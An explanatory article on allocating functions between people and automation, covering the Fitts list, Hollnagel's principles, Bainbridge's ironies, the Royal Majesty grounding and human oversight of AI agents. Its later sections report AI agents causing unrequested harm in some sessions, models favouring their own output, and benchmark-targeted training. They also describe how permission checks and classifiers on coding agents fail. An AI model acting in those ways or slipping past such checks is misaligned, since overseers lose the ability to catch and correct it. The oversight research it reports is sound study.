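# Principles of function allocation between humans and automation

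## What is function allocation, and what are the three principles?

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a human-machine system, which functions people perform, which machines perform, and which they share. A function is something the system has to get done, such as keeping a reactor core cool or keeping two aircraft apart, whether a person or a machine does it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) count function allocation among the most essential activities of human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines. Engineers made such decisions long before anyone had a name for them. For example, James Watt fitted his steam engine with a flying-ball governor, which used a pair of spinning weights to regulate the steam valve so that a person didn't have to.

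Designers can rarely avoid deciding which functions to give to people and which to automation. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance to ensure safety, and whether it is achievable. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) finds very few situations in which both answers are yes. In all other situations, some of the work may fall to people, and someone has to decide which part. Designers who ignore this decision still make it by default. *Cooperation, reliability of socio-technical systems and allocation of function* (Rognin, Salembier and Zouinar, 2000) notes that whoever designs or redesigns a workplace allocates functions "more or less explicitly".

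Splitting work between agents also creates new work, because the agents now have to coordinate. *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation* includes this added work in its account of human-machine teams. For example, a pilot who hands altitude control to the autopilot now has to keep track of what the autopilot is doing. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, in a chapter of *Human factors for engineers* (2004), separates the question of who does what from the question of who is in charge, and adds that deciding who does what also distributes responsibility. Both questions are easiest to answer under static allocation, where the division stays as the designer fixed it. Under dynamic allocation, the division shifts during operation, and who is in charge shifts with it.

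Hollnagel also describes which functions have moved from people to machines. He sorts an operator's work into four activities, from narrowest to broadest: tracking (holding a value within narrow limits), regulating (taking the system from one state to another), monitoring (interpreting how the system behaves and choosing plans), and targeting (setting the goals). Watt's governor did tracking. Later machines took on regulating and much of monitoring, and a few did some targeting. People kept the broadest activities but had less and less contact with the process itself.

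### The three principles

Hollnagel and Andreas Bye summarised the existing approaches as three principles in a 2000 article, "Principles for modelling function allocation". Hollnagel restated them in the 2004 chapter, in a 2005 book with David Woods, and most briefly in the slides *Human factors in control* (2023).

Designers who follow the left-over principle automate everything that can be automated and leave the remaining functions to people. The term "leftover allocation" goes back at least to Robert Bailey in 1982. The reasoning is largely economic, because machines do many things faster and with fewer errors, and labour is expensive. Kitchen Soap, a blog about running web services, credits Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors, with the view that it is reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

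Under the compensatory principle, designers compare what people and machines do well and give each function to the better performer. The principle comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report contains the Fitts list, eleven statements about what humans and the machines of that time each did better. The list is nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

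Under the complementarity principle, designers allocate functions so that people keep the skills and understanding they need to control the process. Hollnagel dates this approach to the 1990s, and Gudela Grote and colleagues published criteria for complementary allocation in 1995. In *Human–machine function allocation*, which covers nuclear control rooms, Bye, Hollnagel and Brendeford (1999) aimed to maximise the operator's understanding of the situation and ability to handle unexpected events. Hollnagel's own version adds function congruence, a deliberate overlap between human and machine functions so that work can move between them.

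The table condenses Hollnagel's comparison from the chapter and the slides. Its last row refers to a joint cognitive system, which is people and machines considered as a single unit. An analyst judges this unit by how well it keeps control of its task.

| Principle | Rule | Main concern | Picture of the operator | Relation between person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-over | Automate whatever technology can do; people do the rest | Efficiency | None stated; in effect another machine, able to cope with whatever remains | Separate parts, with people filling the gaps that technology leaves |
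| Compensatory | Give each function to the better performer | Usability of the interface between person and machine | An information processor with limited capacity and stable abilities | Interaction between two parties whose abilities a designer can compare in advance |
| Complementarity | Divide the work so that people keep their skills and can control the process | Staying in control as conditions change | An adaptive partner who learns and reflects | Co-operation within one joint cognitive system |

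Hollnagel applied these labels largely in retrospect, and probably few engineers ever set out to follow something called the left-over principle. The comparison is not neutral either, because Hollnagel helped to build cognitive systems engineering, the school behind the bottom row, where the operator comes off best. De Winter and Dodou reject the charge that the Fitts list describes people in machine terms, since half of it concerns abilities such as judgment and improvisation that no machine of 1951 had. Still, the three principles have proved useful to others. For example, Hirose (2020), in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, built a simulation study around each one, using an air crash for the compensatory principle, steel production for the left-over principle, and conditionally automated driving for complementarity.

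The word "complementary" causes some confusion because Dickerson and colleagues use it for arrangements in which people and machines each take the tasks that suit their strengths, which is the compensatory principle in Hollnagel's scheme. Under the complementarity principle, by contrast, a designer may give a function to a person who performs it less well than the machine, if doing the work keeps that person able to step in later.

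### One accident under each principle

In many nuclear plants, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils the water around them. When a tube ruptures, reactor water leaks into the steam side. Dickerson and colleagues write that the reactor will probably trip (shut down) automatically, and if it does not, the operator trips it. The operator then works quickly through a procedure to isolate the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing the main steam isolation valve, the steam line drains and the blowdown valves, and redirecting auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Throughout, natural circulation carries cooling water over the fuel without anyone directing it, so this function is allocated to a physical process rather than to a person or a control system.

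The allocations below illustrate Hollnagel's principles using the NRC staff's description of this event, though the staff do not apply those principles themselves. The allocations include one function that is not in the description, diagnosing anything the procedure does not cover.

| Function | Left-over | Compensatory | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | Machine; operator only if it fails | Machine, because it responds faster | Machine, with the cause of the trip on display; operator as backup |
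| Isolate the damaged generator | Machine, because a programmer can encode the procedure | Operator identifies the generator and judges whether the procedure fits; machine works the valves | Operator runs the procedure; machine takes over valve steps if the operator has too much to do |
| Redirect auxiliary feedwater | Machine | Operator decides; machine regulates the flow | Operator orders each change; machine carries it out and reports the result |
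| Diagnose anything unforeseen | Operator, because no program exists for it | Operator, because people reason better from odd evidence | Operator, who has just worked through the earlier steps; machine supplies trends and status |

The top and bottom rows barely differ between designers, who all give the trip to the machine and the unexpected event to the operator. Their designs differ in what the operator does in the minutes before that event, and so in how much the operator knows when, for example, a valve sticks halfway.

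The left-over and compensatory columns differ on who should identify the damaged generator. Suppose that software can do it, but less reliably than an experienced operator. A left-over designer automates it anyway, because it can be automated, while a compensatory designer leaves it to the operator until the software is better. As software improves, the compensatory column therefore becomes more like the left-over one. The complementarity column need not change, because its case for involving the operator doesn't depend on the operator being better at closing valves. However, a person working through steps may be slower than a program, and whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much time the accident allows.

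### Levels of automation

Naming either the machine or the operator seldom describes an allocation fully, because the two can share authority over a single action. Levels of automation describe that sharing on a scale from full manual control to full machine control. De Winter and Dodou point out that the Fitts report already distinguished four degrees: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with machine help in handling data. The best-known scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), has ten levels.

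Levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale, matter most for oversight. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person intervenes within a set time. In the tube rupture, a level 5 system would propose closing the steam isolation valve and wait. A level 6 system would announce the closure and go ahead after, for example, thirty seconds. The outcome is likely to be the same if the operator is paying attention. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the valve stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6, so the designer has to decide whether to risk wrongly leaving it open or wrongly closing it.

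The names for these arrangements vary. Dickerson and colleagues call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. Hollnagel uses "exception" only for a machine that finds a problem and acts on it without needing approval. He advises against this because operators who do not know what the system is doing cannot work with it or take over from it. He prefers consent, or delegation, in which the machine performs specific tasks when the operator orders them. A thirty-second veto falls between these definitions. It keeps the operator informed only if thirty seconds is long enough to understand what the machine is about to do.

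A designer can also set the level of automation separately for each stage of the work, from gathering information and analysing it to deciding and acting. A system might collect and sort readings entirely by itself but wait for a human to decide what to do.

Some researchers reject the middle of the scale. *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* argues that either a person or the automation should control a task, because anything in between harms performance, and that designers should wait to introduce technology until it can take over a task completely. This rule is stricter than the left-over principle, which lets designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a person.

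### Human oversight of AI as an allocation

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately watch an AI system and intervene to make harm rarer or less severe. This definition is condensed from a longer one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* stresses that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately by designating overseers, training them and giving them a place in its structure. Article 14 of the AI Act legally requires oversight by natural persons for high-risk systems in the European Union.

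One example comes from radiology. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review what it flags and decide on treatment. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. This is function allocation in the ordinary sense, because the hospital gives part of the search for bleeding to software and gives people the job of detecting and correcting the software's errors. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, describe the human role as serving as a "firewall" for the deficiencies of AI.

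Hollnagel's grid for process control separates monitoring and detection from control and mitigation, and assigns each set of functions to people or machines. When people monitor and the machine controls, operators have less work and stay involved, but they may come to rely on the automation and be unable to handle unusual situations. When machines do both, the system works well under the conditions its designers planned for, but people lose their understanding and skills. A person who oversees an AI by reviewing every output fits the first arrangement. One who looks only when an automatic alarm sounds has also handed part of the monitoring to the machine.

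Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight by what the overseer has to achieve, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must understand the situation well enough to continue safely. In error detection, the person must notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person must override bad outputs and leave good ones alone reliably enough that person and AI together outperform either alone.

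Any of the three principles can lead a hospital to give radiologists the job of catching errors. The hospital might do so because no software does it, because radiologists do it better, or because reading scans maintains their ability to read them. The job title would be the same in each case, but the hours, training and authority that go with it could differ a great deal.

Assigning the function does not guarantee that anyone can perform it. Zinsli and colleagues hold that people cannot supervise an AI that processes far more data than they can, through a model they do not understand. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about good design, though they accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond people. They also warn of overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

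## What happens when people get whatever machines cannot do?

The left-over principle appeals to designers because machines are often faster, cheaper and less prone to error than people. For example, engineers who trace an outage to a mistyped command have an obvious reason to automate that command.

Hollnagel and Woods accept this argument only if someone can guarantee that the automation will always work correctly and never suddenly need an operator. Their 2005 book, quoted by Kitchen Soap, says that designers may then mechanise everything they can. To give that guarantee, designers would have to anticipate every condition the system will ever meet. Hollnagel and Woods think cases where this is possible are rare and doubt whether any exist.

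When people get whatever is not automated, Hollnagel and Woods find that they are left with two sets of tasks. Some tasks, such as sweeping the floor or loading a conveyor belt, are too infrequent or too expensive to be worth automating. Others are too complex, rare or irregular to automate, and may include tasks that designers cannot analyse or even imagine. Sweeping makes for a dull job, but the difficult tasks can endanger the whole system because designers give them to people without asking whether people can do them.

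The economic argument also has a weakness. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) accept low cost as a reason to automate only if human performance in the whole system does not suffer. They warn that optimising each subsystem does not usually optimise the whole. For example, if a plant fits automatic controllers to twenty pumps, each controller may pay for itself, but the operator now has twenty controllers to supervise and less reason to know how the pumps behave.

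### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known criticism of the left-over principle is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to eliminate them. She notes that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

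Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting with few actions and bring its output smoothly to the target, while inexperienced operators make the output swing around it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. This person will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Because operators usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than average at a time when they are likely to have less. The Fitts report raised the problem of takeover in 1951.

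Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which also fades. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm does not have that time.

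Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

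A more serious problem, according to Bainbridge, is that the company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking it. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check them.

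Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, so she suggests that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She recommends that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Designers who follow the complementarity principle go further and keep operators active throughout.

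### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading, and kept sending positions to the autopilot. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted west. About 34 hours after leaving port it ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

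The ship had several safeguards that could have revealed the error.

| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Warning on the GPS receiver | It chirped for one second, then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. Nobody had connected an external alarm. |
| Data link to the autopilot | The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark. |
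| Position alarm | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now relied on the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. |
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The officers copied them from the GPS. |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the officers did not compare it with the GPS regularly. |
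| Depth alarm | It was still on the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. |

The officers missed other signs on the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. When the ship suddenly veered, he switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond, about five minutes after it had veered.

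The accident supports what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring and the need for a current picture of the process. The hourly chart positions closely resemble her example of the log. The accident is weaker evidence for the loss of skill, because the officers were experienced and had the means to find their position but did not use them. The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have convinced them that they didn't need a second source. It also blamed poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings.

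### Systems that leave nothing critical to people

A defender of the left-over principle could conclude that the Royal Majesty needed more automation. The NTSB found that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. Someone would still have had to make sure the alarm worked, but two independent systems are much less likely to fail at the same time than a single system is to fail.

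Designers can sometimes make a function safe without any human action, as with the natural circulation in the steam generator accident. Westinghouse took this further in its AP1000 reactor, which uses gravity and natural circulation to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without any action by operators. People still have to maintain the equipment and replenish the cooling water after those 72 hours.

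Bainbridge accepts much of this. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She thinks failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. Her difficult cases are systems that cannot stop safely, such as an aircraft in flight.

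The left-over principle could also be worth following where it causes some accidents, if the automation prevents more. We cannot tell from the Royal Majesty's grounding how many other groundings GPS has prevented. To find out, researchers have to measure how people perform with and without the machine, which they have begun to do for AI.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. As agents take over more of this work, people are left approving actions, watching for rare failures and answering for the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to this situation and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

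In their account, agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Users have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it. Developers may then worsen the problem by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries over ones that prompt careful checking.

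Mitchell and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise as a plan unfolds. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that reading them takes the same attention and skill that using agents wears down. Their paper argues for a position and relies partly on users' own reports, so it helps to look separately at what people have measured about attention and about skill.

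The best data on attention come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, though they may also just prefer a different plan.

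Many users have stopped checking individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users in that study gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but did not intervene much more often. Reviewing the finished code is only a partial substitute for checking each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a command an agent ran or a password it read may never appear in the code.

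Anthropic also tested more directly how well people check. It hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests. The automated classifier behind the new "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

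These results support Mitchell and colleagues' view of attention, but they also support automating the checks. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught 6 of those. Adding a human reviewer who behaved like these testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only the commands that the classifier had allowed might do better or worse, because the testers reviewed ordinary requests.

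The experiment has other limits. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than developers do at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Those who reached fifty requests may have been people who click quickly, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% overstates the effect of fatigue. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. It also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but this comparison covers only sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode.

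Auto mode leaves some work to people. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So users check the agent after the classifier has repeatedly blocked it or when a mistake would do the most damage, and by then they have had little recent practice at checking.

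### Do skills fade when AI does the work?

The main evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

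All 19 doctors were experienced, with 27.6 years of practice on average, and three months seems a short time for them to forget how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it, which would make this a problem of attention as much as of skill.

The fall may also have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which made room at the centres for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but patients can differ in other ways. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. The software may have only partly made up for worse searching, or the later patients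 may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the starting rate. However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

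Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to takeover, where people rely on a machine up to the moment it fails. Neither study tests the situation on the Royal Majesty, though, because these doctors knew when the software was off.

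### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or reverse those outputs, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

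Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like this assume abilities that people have not shown. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the oversight required. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to produce evidence that people can do the proposed oversight before adopting an algorithm that depends on it.

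Article 14 avoids part of this objection because it requires providers to make oversight possible rather than assuming that overseers will succeed. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though the permission request let them refuse it. Providers could produce the evidence Green wants much as Anthropic did, by planting known errors in routine work and counting how many the overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such tests, and suggest giving an overseer who misses the planted errors a break, a different task or more training.

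## Can work be divided by comparing what people and machines do best?

Anthropic had its testers and its classifier check the same dangerous commands. The classifier caught far more of them, so Anthropic assigned it most of the checking. Designers who follow the compensatory principle assign every function this way, to whichever of people or machines performs it better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) sets out the comparison behind the principle in eleven statements, known as the Fitts list.

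| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
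| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these statements rested on measurements. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about one and a half seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion.

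A history of engineering psychology from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes how designers use such comparisons. They work backward from the system's goal to the functions it needs, then predict, from theory or simulator experiments, whether a person or a machine would perform each function more reliably and economically. In air traffic control, a machine might calculate whether two flight paths will cross, because that is deduction, while a controller decides what to do about a pilot who reports smoke.

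### What the 1951 report advised

The list was presented as a starting point, with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines people would learn to build, but many later engineers treated it as a formula. The accompanying text also covered factors that the comparisons leave out, such as cost, training and the upkeep of skills. For example, after control centres installed new boards for tracking flights, assistants could no longer see what the controller was doing. They therefore learned less on the job, and the authorities faced the cost of opening special schools.

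Designers later did almost the opposite of what the report advised about monitoring. Fitts and colleagues called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. They doubted that a person could take over in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead, for instance by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand, 32 years before Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation".

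Some critics still misread Fitts's report. For example, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) wrongly attributes to Fitts a complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The line comes from a nineteenth-century textbook that Morris Viteles quoted in the report's foreword. Viteles was illustrating an older approach, which fitted workers to machines, and he wrote that the field was moving away from it.

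Fitts came to criticize the list too. According to de Winter and Dodou, he wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make such a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Jordan's objection

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the statements in such lists were correct, but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them, an engineer has to describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once the description is good enough, the engineer can build a machine that meets it and no longer needs the person. Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier, writing that if we cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows how little psychology we know.

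De Winter and Dodou again reply that nobody can describe abilities such as judgement mechanically. This reply is weaker than it was, because engineers can now train a system on examples without first describing how people do the task. But Jordan's argument is also weaker than it seems, because it shows only that the compensatory principle guarantees people no lasting role. If machines are better at every task, a designer who follows the principle can automate everything, which is a problem only if there is some other reason to keep people.

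### Abilities and situations that change

Hollnagel and Woods object that the method works only if abilities are stable and designers know the situations in advance. Neither people nor AI systems are that stable. Anthropic's testers refused a far higher share of the dangerous commands early in a session than late, so it is unclear which refusal rate a designer should use to represent human ability.

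AI systems change even faster. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models averaged 65% of the available marks on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a score of about 82% for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

A designer can respond by repeating the measurements and, under dynamic allocation, moving work between people and machines as the results change. So this objection applies mostly to designs that are fixed after a single comparison. Repeated testing does not help with faults that nobody has thought of, because neither people nor machines can be tested on them. In practice, the designer leaves those faults to people because of a general belief that people improvise better.

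### The substitution assumption

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticize the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Hollnagel and Dekker add that swapping one part for another works only if the parts don't interact.

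In one example from heart surgery, anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and choose what would appear on the screen. Without this preparation, the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A designer who had only compared how well people and computers display blood pressure would have missed this extra work.

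The same problem affects oversight. Suppose an AI system produces 100 faulty outputs. An AI checker finds 90 of them, and a person working alone finds 80.

| Who checks | Faulty outputs that slip through |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 |
| AI checker alone | 10 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 2 |
| Both, if the person relies on the checker and finds only 3 of the 10 it missed | 7 |
| Both, if the person also dismisses 5 of the checker's correct warnings | 12 |

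Suppose an automated checker finds 90 of 100 faults and a person working alone finds 80. If their misses are independent, the person finds 8 of the 10 faults that the checker missed, which leaves 2. A person who trusts the checker looks less carefully and misses more. A person who can also overrule the checker may make the pair perform worse than the checker alone. The separate scores are the same in all these cases, so a designer cannot use them to predict how the pair will perform.

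People and machines can also miss the same things when neither relies on the other. Anthropic's testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that looked harmless to the testers were also hard for the classifier to detect.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than people or models alone. People and models made systematically different mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

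Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should stop asking who does what and instead ask how people and automation can work well together. Their argument may not require dropping the first question. A designer can accept that automation changes the work left to people and still allocate functions, as long as someone tests the whole arrangement and not just its parts.

### The case for keeping the list

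De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory, using six criteria:

- **Plausibility:** it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that machines take over what they do better.
- **Explanatory adequacy:** its statements are consistent with each other and with what psychologists knew.
- **Interpretability:** people can easily understand it.
- **Simplicity:** it has no equations or interlocking parts.
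- **Descriptive adequacy:** designers have in fact automated routine work and left planning and diagnosis to people.
- **Generalisability:** it covers physical and mental work, and they argue that it has held up over six decades.

They also criticise the alternatives, arguing that theories that stress complementarity give designers many things to consider but no answer about whether to automate a particular function. This makes the theories hard to test and not much use to an engineer who has to decide.

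The complaint is fair, but De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a way to explain allocations that designers have already made, not as a guide to making new ones. The list could predict designers' choices perfectly even if those choices were causing accidents.

Their case for generalisability also relied partly on what AI could do in 2011. They accepted that computers had overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. But they thought that the 1960s hopes for strong AI had not been met, and that people would still be the ones to see the bigger picture, reason inductively and improvise.

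### The human column in 2026

Much of the human column has since become doubtful. Detecting faint signals depends more on sensors than on AI, and even in 1951 instruments could respond to wavelengths that people cannot see or hear. By 2011, computers were competing with people at perceiving patterns and recalling facts.

Fitts and colleagues described induction as what scientists and mathematicians do when they form new principles from masses of data, and wrote that nobody had built a machine that could do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model it describes has helped solve mathematical problems that had long been open. Checking a proof is deduction, which Fitts and colleagues had already assigned to machines, but finding one usually also involves guessing which ideas are worth trying.

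Improvisation also looks less certain to remain a human advantage. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar environments that it has to explore before it can solve anything. GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Judgement is the strongest remaining entry on the list of what people do better than machines. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round had eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well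 as a contractor would.

Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks can overstate what machines can do because they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks.

There is also no single machine to compare with people, because machines differ in what they do best. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This makes compensatory allocation difficult, since a designer has to describe a weakness before assigning the work to someone else.

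### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

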